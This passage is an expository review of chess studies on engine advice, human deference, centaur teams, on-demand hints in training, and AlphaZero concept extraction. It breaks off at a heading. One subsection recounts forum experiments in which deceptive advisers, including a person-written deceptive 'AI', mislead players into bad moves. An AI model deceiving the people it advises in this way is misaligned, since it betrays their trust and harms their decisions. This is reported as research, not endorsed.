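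### Tests with simulated and real players

To calculate Q_H, the researchers needed a model of how people play. They trained an existing Leela network further on 256 million positions from Lichess blitz games, with the player's rating as an extra input. For any rating from 400 to 2800, the model predicts which moves a player might make and how the game is likely to end.

They first tested single interventions in 500,000 positions from real games, 100,000 at each of five ratings from 800 to 2400. In each position they tried the human's move, Stockfish's move and the value-aware move, then had the model play both sides to the end of the game 64 times. The value-aware move did best at every rating. Its advantage over Stockfish's move was more than 2 percentage points at 800 and about 0.3 at 2400, where players are better at following up the engine's moves.

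This test is partly circular because the same model recommended the moves and played out the games. If the model overestimates how well players of a certain strength handle a type of position, the recommendation and the simulated result will both reflect that error.

The comparison also mixes two advantages. Stockfish assumes perfect play by both sides, whereas the human model predicts mistakes by both. A value-aware move can therefore score well because the player finds it easy to follow up or because the opponent finds it hard to answer. Someone who wants to win may not care which, but advice that sets traps for the opponent differs from advice that keeps the game manageable for the player.

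In a second simulation, the helper could intervene many times in a game, whenever the expected gain passed a set threshold. For players rated 800, value-aware advice beat Stockfish's even when the helper made up to half of their moves. For players rated 2400, it did so only when the helper made up to about 5 percent of their moves, or two in a 40-move game. With more frequent help, Stockfish's advice was better, as the example of the sacrifice suggests, because a helper that will be there for the next move can recommend a more difficult one now.

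The researchers also found that, for 800-rated players, the helper often stepped in during attacks on an exposed enemy king. They suggest that weak players, unlike strong ones, need help to finish such attacks.

For the human test, Narayanan and colleagues recruited 20 players through chess clubs. Each played 30 games, ten for each kind of move, against the model set to a similar rating. The players received no advice. They started from the position after the move, so they had no earlier chance to think or to be lazy. Differences between the three kinds of move must therefore come from the positions. This makes the test the cleanest available evidence that a strong move can leave a person with a position they can't handle.

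However, the positions were far from typical. Detecting such small differences in a fair sample would have taken tens of thousands of games, so the researchers chose 100 positions where the model predicted that the value-aware move would do at least 20 percentage points better than both Stockfish's move and the player's likely choice. The results show what happens in such positions, but not how often they come up.

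| Players' rating | Number of players | Value-aware move compared with Stockfish's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 800–1600 | 7 | Better, by more than 35 points |
| 1600–2000 | 6 | Significantly better |
| 2000–2400 | 7 | No difference found |

The model had predicted a gap of at least 20 points in every group. A smaller gap than predicted is normal in a test like this, because the positions with the largest predicted advantage also tend to be the ones where the model is most mistaken. That may explain the result in the strongest group, especially as strong players are harder to model. A moderate advantage could still exist there, since with 70 games for each kind of move, the margin of error on the difference is about 17 points either way. The much larger gap than predicted in the weakest group is more surprising. Real players with low ratings apparently handle positions reached by Stockfish's moves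 even worse than the model does.

The fast pace may have added to their trouble. Each side had three minutes for the game plus two seconds a move, and participants finished all 30 games in about an hour, or two minutes a game. A sacrifice that needs four exact moves is much harder to play at that pace than in a tournament game.

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* reports a related problem in collaborative versions of chess. Engines built to play near-optimal moves were inadequate partners for weaker engines, and agents designed with the weaker partner in mind did better. The partners in these experiments were programs, but people who take a strong engine's advice face the same difficulty, because they have to follow up on its moves themselves.

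### What one or two engine moves are worth

In these simulations, the choice between Stockfish's move and the value-aware one made a difference of at most 2.5 points in an average position. The timing of the advice can matter far more. Keren (2026) measured the effect of timing in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, a study of how much a chess player gains by cheating only once or twice in a game. Both sides were versions of Stockfish weakened to a rating of 1500, and a full-strength helper with a nominal rating of 3190 could replace a fixed number of White's moves.

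Keren compared three ways of choosing the moments. The first was to pick them at random. The second was to intervene when the strong move improved White's expected score by more than a set threshold. The third compared the gain from intervening now with the value of waiting:

intervene if U(s) ≥ W(s) + θ

U(s) is the expected gain in the final score from playing the strong move now, with weak play by both sides afterwards. W(s) is the expected gain from saving the intervention for the best later opportunity, which Keren estimated from 100,000 earlier games. The margin θ is a constant Keren tuned by trial and error. If U(s) is 0.25 and W(s) is 0.18, the helper steps in as long as θ is no more than 0.07.

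The table gives White's average score. Without help it was about 0.51, slightly above one half because White moves first.

| Engine moves allowed | Random moments | Gain above a threshold | Gain compared with waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 | not tested |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.907 | not tested |
| 5 | 0.585 | not tested | not tested |

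One superhuman move at a random moment made practically no difference, and five at random moments helped less than a single well-timed one. Most positions have either several adequate moves or an obvious best one, so even a weak player often needs no help. The best single intervention was worth about 140 rating points by the Elo formula, and the best pair was worth about 255.

Keren also tested a version with hindsight. It played out a second branch of the game, in which the helper waited for the next opportunity, and counted the better of the two results. The average result rose from 0.705 to 0.743. Keren takes this as a sign that the timing could still improve, but part of the rise is luck, because picking the better of two uncertain results raises the average even if both moments are equally good.

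People would probably gain less than these engines did, because they are worse at turning an advantage into a win. Keren checked this with Lichess games between players rated about 1500. When White had an expected score of 0.75 at move 30, the weakened engines went on to score 0.81 on average and the humans 0.64. Across ten such comparisons, the engines scored 0.08 more on average. Keren therefore subtracts 0.08 from the engine result and estimates that one well-timed move would give a human a score of about 0.63, which is still worth about 85 rating points.

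This correction is rough. The true figure for humans could be lower, because the difference between engines and people was 0.05 when the advantage at move 30 was small and 0.17 when it was large, and a well-timed intervention is meant to produce a large advantage. It could also be higher, because weakened engines make different mistakes from people, and a human player may give the helper better opportunities to prevent a blunder. Keren's helper also always recommended the engine's top-ranked move, and a move chosen to suit the player's ability might have helped more.

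Such help would be hard to detect from the moves alone. Two engine moves in a 40-move game raise the share of moves that match the engine's best move by at most 5 percentage points, which is easy to miss in a single game. If experts get over 70 percent of the benefit from a warning alone, as Poulidis and colleagues found, an accomplice might only have to signal to a strong player that the moment is critical, and the player would still choose every move.

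## When players follow or override a stronger adviser

Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, studied how 102 tournament players in Lebanon decided whether to take advice. The players gave their own answers before seeing an adviser's, and they kept their own far more often than they should have. The advisers were people rather than engines.

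### Tournament players who kept their first answer

For each of 20 positions from past games, players chose whether White or Black was ahead and whether the lead was 0.7 or 2.4 pawns. The engine's evaluation counted as the right answer. After each set of ten, the players saw someone else's answers to the same positions and had four minutes to revise their own. One adviser, an International Master (the title below grandmaster), was rated 2335, higher than any participant, and got 75 percent right. The other, an unrated casual player, got 15 percent right, which is worse than guessing. About half the participants knew which adviser's answers they were seeing. The rest knew only that the two advisers were equally likely. Each player earned $10 if one randomly chosen answer was correct.

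The researchers split the players at the median rating. The table shows the players' results in the rounds with the master's advice. The third row comes from a rule, explained below, that compares the player's accuracy with the adviser's.

| | Stronger half | Weaker half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct before the advice | 41.2% | 32.9% |
| Correct after it | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Correct if they had followed the rule | 72.8% | 72.5% |
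| Share of the possible gain they achieved | 30% | 24% |

Both halves gained 9.6 percentage points, so the gap between them stayed the same. If everyone had copied the master, the gap would have disappeared. The experiment was large enough to detect a big narrowing but could have missed a small one.

The weaker players lost more on average by keeping their first answers because those answers were wrong more often. When they knew that the master disagreed with them, they kept their own answer 47 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the stronger players, so stubbornness doesn't explain the difference. They also compromised more, moving towards the master's answer without reaching it in 12 percent of these disagreements, compared with 2.5 percent for the stronger players. Only an exact match counted, so a compromise was wrong whenever the master was right, although splitting the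 difference often makes sense when estimating a quantity.

The table probably overstates what the players gave up. It includes players who didn't know whose advice they had, but only in the rounds where the advice came from the master. If they had followed anonymous advice, they would also have copied the casual player in the other round. Among players who knew the adviser, the stronger half gave up 21 points and the weaker half 28, a difference that could be due to chance. The rule also uses the advisers' accuracy, which nobody told the players. The researchers hadn't planned this part of the analysis.

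It isn't clear why the players held on to their answers. Writing an answer down may have anchored them to it, or they may have been overconfident. They probably knew the master was the better player, since ratings are public and tournament players take them seriously. Bouacida and colleagues also asked how much participants like to be in control, but their responses didn't predict who would ignore advice.

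Some players also made the opposite mistake. Even when players knew the adviser was the casual player, the weaker half switched to his answer in 14 percent of disagreements and the stronger half in 9.5 percent. When they didn't know who the adviser was, they showed no sign of being able to tell good advice from bad.

Players would probably follow an engine more readily than they followed the master, since Bouacida and colleagues note that chess players have long treated computer analysis as the gold standard. How often players ignored the master is therefore a poor guide to how often they would ignore an engine. Players who ignored an engine's good advice would still do worse, and by a larger margin than those who ignored the master, because the engine's answers in this task would all have been correct by definition.

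Accepting an engine's evaluation is also safer than accepting its move, because the player then has to follow up the move, as the INSEAD experiment showed. A player may therefore have a good reason to decline an engine's move that doesn't apply to its evaluation.

### Calibrated deference

A player's deference is calibrated if they follow the adviser when its error rate on this kind of decision is lower than their own, and otherwise keep their own answer. Suppose the player is right with probability p and the adviser with probability q. When they disagree, at most one of them can be right, and the cases where both are right cancel out:

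q − p = P(only the adviser is right) − P(only the player is right)

Whoever is more accurate overall is therefore right more often when the two disagree. For the stronger half of the players in Lebanon, q − p was about 0.34, so in 100 positions the master was right and the player wrong about 34 more times than the reverse.

Bouacida and colleagues applied the same rule to anonymous advice. An anonymous adviser was equally likely to be one who is right 75 percent of the time or one who is right 15 percent of the time, so the advice was right 45 percent of the time on average. A player whose own accuracy is below 45 percent should therefore follow it. The stronger and weaker halves of the players both averaged below 45 percent, but when they disagreed with an anonymous adviser, the stronger half kept their own answer 80 percent of the time and the weaker half 64 percent.

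An adviser can be better than a player overall but worse at one kind of decision. In an invented example, a player faces 100 positions. In 80 of them, the adviser is right 90 percent of the time and the player 50 percent. In the other 20, the adviser is right 40 percent of the time and the player 60 percent.

| What the player does | Correct in the 80 | Correct in the 20 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
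| Never follows the adviser | 40 | 12 | 52 |
| Follows in a random half of the positions | 56 | 10 | 66 |
| Always follows | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Follows only in the 80 | 72 | 12 | 84 |

This player can lose up to 32 correct answers by deferring too little and up to 4 by deferring too much. These losses depend on the mix of positions. With 20 of the first kind and 80 of the second, a player who never followed the adviser would get 58 right, one who always followed would get 50, and a calibrated one would get 66. If an adviser is better at every kind of decision, a player cannot defer too much by this standard. An engine very nearly meets that condition when the only question is which move is objectively best.

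### Sharing a move with an AI

In hand-and-brain chess, two partners share each move. The "brain" names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the "hand" decides which one to move and where. *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) let people choose their role on every turn, while an AI took the other. Eight members of a local chess club, rated from 400 to 2200, each played a full game against a bot of roughly their own strength. They won five games and drew three. Their partner was Maia, the model trained on human games, set to a rating of 1500, which made it stronger than some players and weaker than others. The players weren't told its strength.

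Players chose the hand 192 times and the brain 189 times, not counting each game's first move or positions that were already decided. They switched roles on 133 of these 381 turns, or 35 percent. Because a player has to switch away from a role before switching back, the two directions must have been about equally common. In interviews, players said they let the AI name the piece in the opening, when they had many options, or when they didn't know what to do. They named the piece themselves when a particular one had to move, for example because it was under attack.

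Before a switch, players' eyes moved more widely over the board, and positions tended to score slightly higher on fragility, a measure of how close a game is to being decided. Players' faces also showed a little more surprise, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Players made worse moves on turns with a switch, losing an average of 43 centipawns compared with 33 on other turns. Switching may not have been the cause, since players switched more in fragile positions, where mistakes are easier to make.

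These comparisons treat the 381 turns as independent, but they come from only eight people, so one player who looks around more and switches more could produce much of the pattern. The researchers also trained a model to predict switches from these signals, and it was right 65 percent of the time. Always predicting "no switch" would also have been right on about 65 percent of turns, though it would have missed every switch. This comparison is approximate because the model made a prediction every second rather than once per turn.

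Players' trust in the AI seemed to depend on the result of the game. Those who won rated it 3.5 out of 6 on average, and those who drew rated it 1.8. A single result is weak evidence of how good a partner is at each kind of decision, so players who judge a partner by one result will find it hard to know when to defer to it.

### Teams of humans and engines

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) dates the start of advanced chess to 1998, with individual players who each consulted an engine. Later "freestyle" tournaments let teams combine several people and engines. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that between 2005 and 2008 these teams, known as centaurs, did better than the best humans and the best engines alone. Team members said they had worked out which decisions they could make better than their program, even though it was the stronger player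 overall. The best engines were then only slightly stronger than the world's top players, so a good human could add more than today.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) asked which human skills mattered in such games. They followed 112 players through 4,929 ordinary games, 905 centaur games and 122 games in which engines played alone after people had chosen and configured them. The data run to 2017. In ordinary games, a player rated 183 points higher was about 22 percentage points more likely to win and 16 percentage points less likely to lose. In centaur games, a higher rating did not make a player more likely to win.

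Players with higher ratings still lost centaur games a little less often, so Krakowski and colleagues' conclusion that engines made traditional chess skill obsolete in these formats is slightly too strong. The researchers call this effect negligible, but it is about 2 percentage points for the same 183-point rating difference. The effect was larger in the 499 games where they could also adjust for the engine's rating.

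Past success in centaur games was a better predictor. A player one standard deviation higher on this measure was 7.6 points more likely to win, and the measure had no clear relationship with ordinary chess rating. Some people were evidently better at working with engines, and the researchers suggest that their skill lay in selecting an engine, adjusting its settings and building its opening database. But because the measure comes from earlier results, it doesn't explain how these people kept doing well. The researchers looked for an account of how people add value when the engine plays alone but didn't find one.

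It also doesn't show that these people improved on the engine. Someone who overrules it less often, and so does less damage, would also have a better record than other centaurs. Ciancarini and Pareschi separate the two possibilities by comparing the performance P of the human H, the AI A and the team H+A:

augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H+A) − max(P(H), P(A))

If a player rated 1800 teams up with an engine rated 3150 and together they perform at 3100, the team performs 1,300 points above the human's rating but 50 below the engine's. Ciancarini and Pareschi call the human an "asymmetric error channel", because someone much weaker than the engine has few chances to improve its move and many to spoil it.

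A team can still do better than both its members if it finds answers that neither would have reached alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) includes this possibility in its definition of complementarity. In chess, a player might suggest an idea that the engine discarded early in its search, and the engine might then find the right way to carry it out.

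There is little evidence on whether this still happens. Ciancarini and Pareschi classified 84 chess studies from 2023 to 2026, and seven evaluated human–AI synergy, which the classification didn't separate from augmentation. Shoresh tested the idea with programs, using Maia in place of the human and Leela as the engine. The results suggest that such a team could improve considerably on either member, and a network trained to recognise which of them had the advantage did so better than a chess expert. Human-like moves may therefore plausibly help a strong engine sometimes, but this doesn't show that a person would know when to insist on one. The tournament data can't answer the question either, because they end before engines with neural networks became generally available.

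### When the adviser is lying

In nearly all chess studies, the adviser is honest and usually right. The INSEAD tool named the best move, and even the casual player in Lebanon was trying to give correct answers. If advice is always good, a player who follows all of it without thinking looks perfectly calibrated. These studies are therefore much better at detecting when players defer too little than when they defer too much.

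*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes a game among members of the online forum LessWrong in which a player called Alex received advice from three people, knowing that two of them wanted him to lose. All three advisers were somewhat stronger than Alex, and his opponent was a weak computer program. Alex won, but afterwards he gave one of the two liars a 70 percent chance of being the honest adviser.

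That liar had given mostly good advice to gain Alex's trust and planned to betray it later, but the opponent collapsed before he could. At one point he talked Alex out of a queen move, which the honest adviser had supported, with a made-up warning that the queen would be trapped. An engine later showed that the danger was real, so the lie may have saved the game. Alex had judged the moves more than the advisers, and took it as a strong sign when all three advisers recommended the same move. That was sensible, because the honest adviser had to be one of them.

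In the second game, a beginner with much stronger advisers lost. Short of time, he captured a rook on the advice of someone he was sure was lying, while the honest adviser insisted that the capture was a terrible mistake. The player in the first game had trusted the wrong person and still won. Zane later wrote that the project never got beyond these two games, which are far too few to show how often people can resist misleading advice.

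In a November 2023 reader challenge listed on LessWrong's *Chess* page, a forum member wrote the arguments for one honest and one deceptive "AI". One reader questioned both about a position and chose the deceptive one's move with about 75 percent confidence. The move turned a winning position into a losing one. Even after checking with an engine, the reader didn't think he could realistically have caught the lie.

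## A twelve-week course with help on request

In the experiments so far, players had advice for only a few games or a few sets of positions, too short a time to learn much from it. In *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning*, Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani (2025) gave chess students help for twelve weeks and then tested them without it. They report that students who could ask for the best move whenever they liked improved less than half as much as students who couldn't.

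The course had 216 students, according to Glessmer's blog post about the paper, *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*. All belonged to chess clubs and had trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger. Their coaches reminded them to practise, and they earned $10 for taking part plus bonuses of up to $150.

### The platform and the button

The students practised at home on an app the researchers had built and kept up their usual lessons with a coach. The project's web page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, describes how they played training games against an engine set to their own level. At critical positions, the app automatically displayed a message that there was an optimal move, without naming it, so these tips were attention signals. After the student moved, the app either confirmed the choice or showed the missed move with an explanation.

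The researchers gave one group, chosen at random, a button that revealed the best move, the idea behind it and a suggested continuation. Nothing else differed between the groups. At a critical position, all the students could eventually see the right move, but those without the button had to commit to a move of their own first. During the rest of the game, only students with the button could get answers. They learned less than the other students, even though they had access to more information.

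Students also played test games and took quizzes, in which they compared positions and answered questions about chess without the help they had in training. A leaderboard ranked them by how much they practised and how well they played.

### Gains of 30 and 64 percent

*How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, Poulidis's account of the study in INSEAD Knowledge, reports that after twelve weeks students with the button had improved by 30 percent and students without the button by 64 percent. Both figures are for play without AI help. Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of Hamsa Bastani's business school, adds that the difference persisted in tests some weeks later. The gains therefore look like learning rather than imitation or deference.

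Neither article gives the scale behind the percentages, so the table shows where the two groups would finish on two possible scales if both had started at 100.

| Type of measure | With the button | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A score that rises, such as points on a test | 130 | 164 |
| An error that falls, such as centipawn loss | 70 | 36 |

Students with the button finish about a fifth below the others on the first scale and make almost twice as much error on the second. Either result would fit the description "less than half as much" learning.

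It is also uncertain how much of the improvement carries over to games against people, since the students trained against an engine.

During training, the students with the button played better at first. The others gradually caught up, and by the end they played about as well on their own as the first group did with the engine's help. A coach who looked only at the early training games would have thought the button was working.

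### Problems within reach

Poulidis and colleagues think that students with the button lost practice on problems just within their reach. Students lose little by asking for the answer to an easy problem, because they already know how to solve it. They may also lose little by asking about a very hard one, because they would probably have failed anyway. But they miss practice when they ask for the answer to a problem they could have solved with some effort.

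To test this, the researchers compared help requests on problems of different difficulty, relative to each student's skill. Students learned less when they asked for help on problems that were challenging but feasible for them. Asking for help on trivial problems, or on problems far beyond their ability, made little difference to how much they learned.

The result fits the explanation, but it is weaker evidence than the comparison between the two groups. The researchers randomly chose which students had the button, but the students chose when to press it. A student who gives up quickly will press it on solvable problems and may also learn slowly for other reasons. The same self-selection complicates the Lichess data on voluntary review. A better test would switch the button off at randomly chosen positions.

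The researchers call this range of problems the zone of proximal development, a term from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. Glessmer objects that Vygotsky meant the gap between what learners can do alone and what they can do with guidance from an adult or a more capable peer. On that definition, the zone is where help should be most useful. The two uses are compatible if the automatic tip counts as guidance, since it may let a student solve a problem they otherwise couldn't, whereas naming the move leaves them nothing to solve.

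In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. They varied the cost of asking an AI for help, and people asked more often when the cost was lower. Those who asked did worse once the help ended, and worse than expected from their assisted results. People who did more of the reasoning themselves gained more skill. These links with later skill are again correlations, because people chose how often to ask.

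In an older experiment, *Monitoring accuracy and self-regulation when learning to play a chess endgame*, novices also did better with less freedom. During the learning phase, those who had to choose at least two moves per exercise to study again outperformed those who could choose any number, but the first group may simply have studied more.

### Fewer training games

Students with the button also played 24 percent fewer training games during the twelve-week course. The researchers' other explanation is that the button made training less rewarding. In surveys after the course, many students said that pressing it reduced their sense of accomplishment. One said, "I want to think for myself, not use the button."

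The drop in games is a solid result because students were randomly assigned to groups, but the evidence for the reason comes only from what students said. Another possible reason is that games with many requests took longer, because each revealed move came with an explanation and a continuation to read. If both groups spent the same number of hours on the app, fewer games would not indicate lower motivation.

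Playing fewer games is unlikely to explain the whole difference in learning. If students' gains were proportional to the number of games they played, playing 24 percent fewer would have reduced a gain of 64 percent to about 49 percent. The actual gain was 30 percent, so the missing games would account for about 15 of the 34 percentage points between the groups. For the missing games to account for all 34, doubling the number of games would have to multiply the gain by almost seven, but practice usually brings diminishing returns. Even 15 points is probably too many, because some of the improvement must have come from the coaching that both groups received.

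The rest of the difference comes from how much students learned per game. Dividing each group's gain by its relative number of games gives about 39 for students with the button and 64 for those without, a 38 percent reduction.

### More requests each week

Students with the button asked for help about five times a game in the first week and eleven times in the twelfth. By the end, they asked to see the best move once every three to four moves.

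They seem to have known that this was a mistake. In a follow-up interview, one student said, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." When the researchers asked which kind of training they would choose in future, 40 percent of the students with the button picked "no tips", the most common answer. However, the surveys and interviews took place after the course, so they are good evidence of what students thought by then but weaker evidence that students already believed it in the early weeks and pressed the button anyway.

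Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, offer a theory of why an extra option can do harm even though people are free to ignore it. In their model of junior researchers who have access to AI, resisting a tempting option takes effort, so AI can leave a researcher worse off even if they never use it. The same reasoning could explain why some students would rather train without the button. But "no tips" would also have removed the automatic tips, and some students may just have disliked the interruptions. In some cases in the model, AI also leads people to acquire more skill.

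The rise in requests may have causes other than weak self-control. If the app adjusted the engine's level to students' training results, those who won by using the button would have met opponents too strong to handle alone, and would have needed more help. The leaderboard may also have contributed. It ranked students partly on performance, and if training games counted, students could climb it by pressing the button.

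### Motivation and skill

The button reduced learning much less for students who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study, though they still learned less than similar students without it. INSEAD Knowledge treats those hours as a measure of motivation. Knowledge at Wharton instead describes the motivated students as those who played because they enjoyed chess.

Hours of chess could also matter for a reason unrelated to motivation. Someone who plays ten hours a week elsewhere gets a smaller share of their practice from the app, so its design should affect them less.

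Skill gave no such protection. Beginners and advanced players both relied on the button too much, although one might expect better players to judge more accurately when they need help. But 216 students is a small sample for this comparison. When researchers split a sample into two equal halves and compare the effect in each, the margin of error on the difference is about twice as wide as the margin on the overall effect, so they could easily miss a moderate advantage for skilled players.

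### No randomised group without AI

Both groups received automatic tips, so the experiment compares two ways of giving help but can't establish whether either is better than training without AI. Glessmer reports that the researchers also compared both groups with students who never had the app, and that both groups learned more. But that comparison wasn't randomized. Students who joined the study may have been keener, and they also got extra games, reminders and money, any of which could have helped them learn even without the tips.

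Students with the button got better at chess, but they improved less than the others did. INSEAD Knowledge's warning of "skill atrophy" is therefore too strong for these results.

Experiments in other subjects have included students without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarises one in high school mathematics, in which access to a standard ChatGPT interface raised practice grades by 48 percent but lowered grades on exams taken without AI by 17 percent. A tutor that gave hints raised practice grades without lowering exam grades. Deming (2026), in *The education of an AI skeptic*, reviewed 75 studies of AI in education, most of them randomised trials, and counted 49 with broadly positive results, 16 with mixed or null results and ten with negative ones. Automatic tips may well be better than no AI in chess too, but testing that would require a third group without AI.

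### Dropout and clubs

Some people usually drop out of a twelve-week home course. Neither university article gives the number of students who did. If more students dropped out of one group than the other, those who took the final tests would no longer be randomly split between the groups.

Dropout would have to be both heavy and lopsided to produce the whole difference. Suppose the button had no effect, a fifth of the students with the button dropped out, and nobody in the other group did. The students with the button who stayed improved by 30 percent on average, so the missing fifth would have had to improve by 200 percent to bring their group's average up to 64 percent. Dropout could still have made the difference look somewhat larger or smaller than it was. It could also explain part of the rise in requests, if the students who stopped playing were those who seldom pressed the button.

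Clubs are another possible complication. Members of a club share a coach and training partners, so their results tend to be similar. If researchers assign whole clubs to one condition or the other, they have less information than the number of students suggests. The usual correction is

effective number of students = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of students, m the number in each club and ρ the correlation between members of the same club. With 12 clubs of 18 students and a correlation of 0.1, 216 students would provide only as much information as 80 unrelated ones.

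Both articles describe random assignment of individual students, not clubs, which largely avoids this problem because members of the same club can end up in different groups. But clubmates can talk to each other. A student who learned that another member had a button might have lost heart or tried harder, and either reaction would have changed the difference between the groups.

### Thinking time on Lichess

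If students learn less when they skip the effort of finding a move, players who think longer should improve faster. In *Learning in online chess increases with more time spent thinking*, Schut, Russek and colleagues (2025) studied 1,873 Lichess players, each of whom had played hundreds to thousands of games over months to years. Players who spent more time planning before their moves improved more, as did those who encountered a greater variety of opening positions.

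Faster decisions tend to be better in professional tournaments, but that doesn't contradict this result, because players may learn the most from the hard positions that slow them down.

The Lichess study offers only correlational evidence for the researchers' account, because players chose how long to think and what to play. Someone who is serious about improving may choose slower games and also read books, take lessons and go over their mistakes. Variety could also partly result from improvement, since players who climb the ratings meet new opponents with different openings. If variety does help people learn, engine review might have a hidden drawback, because players in *Who Benefits from AI?* who had asked for more reviews were also more likely to repeat an opening, though this too is only a correlation.

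Hamsa Bastani suggests making students wait 30 seconds before they see a hint, or limiting how many hints they can request. The twelve-week course tested neither idea. Researchers could measure the effect of thinking time directly by giving the delay to some students at random. Those students could get the same answers as the others but would have half a minute to look for the move first.

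## Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to four grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people chess ideas that only a machine had, whereas the twelve-week course taught ideas that coaches already knew. They extracted patterns from AlphaZero's neural network, turned them into puzzles and gave the puzzles to four grandmasters. All four solved more puzzles after studying AlphaZero's solutions. The result is encouraging, but it rests on 103 answers, and the study counted an answer as right only if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

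Strong players, including Carlsen, had already taken ideas from AlphaZero's published games. Schut and colleagues argue that people who study games this way interpret AlphaZero's play using human concepts, which limits what they can find. The researchers therefore searched the network without starting from a list of human ideas.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although it was not trained on human games. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent in deeper layers. The deeper layers may hold ideas that people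 lack, or they may store familiar ideas in a form that is harder to read.

### A concept as a direction

When AlphaZero evaluates a position, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers called activations. Layer 19, where Schut and colleagues found many of their concepts, produces 16,384 activations. The researchers treat a concept as a direction in the space of all such lists, written as a vector v. To measure how strongly a position expresses the concept, they multiply each activation by the matching entry of v and add up the results. This assumes the network stores concepts as directions. The assumption has worked well in other networks, but the method will miss any concept stored another way.

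To find a direction, the researchers use AlphaZero's search, which produces a preferred line of play and other lines that it rejects. They look for a v that gives the preferred line the higher score at every step:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|

subject to v·z⁺_t ≥ v·z⁻_t for every step t

Here z⁺_t is the activations t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻_t is those at the same point in the rejected one. Minimising the sum pushes most entries of v to zero, so the concept depends on few neurons. In practice the inequality needs a positive margin, because otherwise an all-zero v would satisfy it.

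In this invented example the network has three neurons and the margin is 1. The solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0).

| Position | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred line, step 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Rejected line, step 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Preferred line, step 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Rejected line, step 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.0 |

The first neuron is enough to separate the two lines, so the method ignores the others.

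The researchers reverse the inequality for plans that are good because they prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. They also compare the preferred line with rejected lines that branch off a few moves later, which leaves fewer directions that fit by accident. They discard pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since its choice between them may have been arbitrary.

The researchers took their starting positions from AlphaZero's games, choosing those where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. The stronger version has an expected score of about 0.61 against the weaker one, so these positions should involve things the program learned late in its training.

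### Two filters

Most directions found this way are useless for teaching. Some apply to a single position, and others describe ideas people already have.

Schut and colleagues looked for the useful concepts by testing whether they could teach each one to another network. For each concept, they collected more positions that satisfy the same inequalities and called these positions prototypes. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of the prototypes. They trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts.

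The remaining concepts were quick to teach. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, students reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. Other students, trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, improved less on both the concept and random positions, so the prototypes probably taught some general chess as well as the concept.

The other filter tests whether a concept is new to people. The researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network. For each set of activations, they computed the rank, which is the number of independent directions needed to describe the set. In layer 19 the rank was 7,857 for the human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's, about 5 percent more. In the layer that chooses moves, the figures were 6,544 and 6,771.

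They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from k directions taken from the human games, and again from k directions taken from AlphaZero's games:

novelty = error with human directions − error with AlphaZero's directions

A concept passed if its novelty was positive for every k the researchers tried. This filter removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, so 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

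A concept passes the filter if AlphaZero's games describe it better than human games do. The concept may still appear in human games, and even if it rarely does, grandmasters may already know it, since they can understand plans they seldom get to carry out. The comparison also takes place inside a network trained on AlphaZero's own games, so it may favour those games.

### A sacrifice that depends on one pawn

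In one of the published puzzles, White has to decide where to develop a bishop. The grandmaster put it on e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero first puts it on g5, provoking Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. Each side has spent one extra move, and the position is the one the grandmaster chose except that Black's pawn is on h6.

A few moves later, Black moves a knight to g4, opening a bishop's line of attack on White's queen on d4. White ignores the threat and takes the knight with a pawn. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop recaptures. White has given up a queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six. White has no immediate attack and goes on developing pieces. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, and would be lost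 without that pawn.

The concept is hard to name because any novelty lies in combining two familiar ideas, provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen. The researchers describe it loosely as using tactical threats for long-term aims, and concede that it isn't obvious what this puzzle shares with the others in its group. The grandmaster who studied the concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four new ones afterwards.

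### The grandmasters' scores

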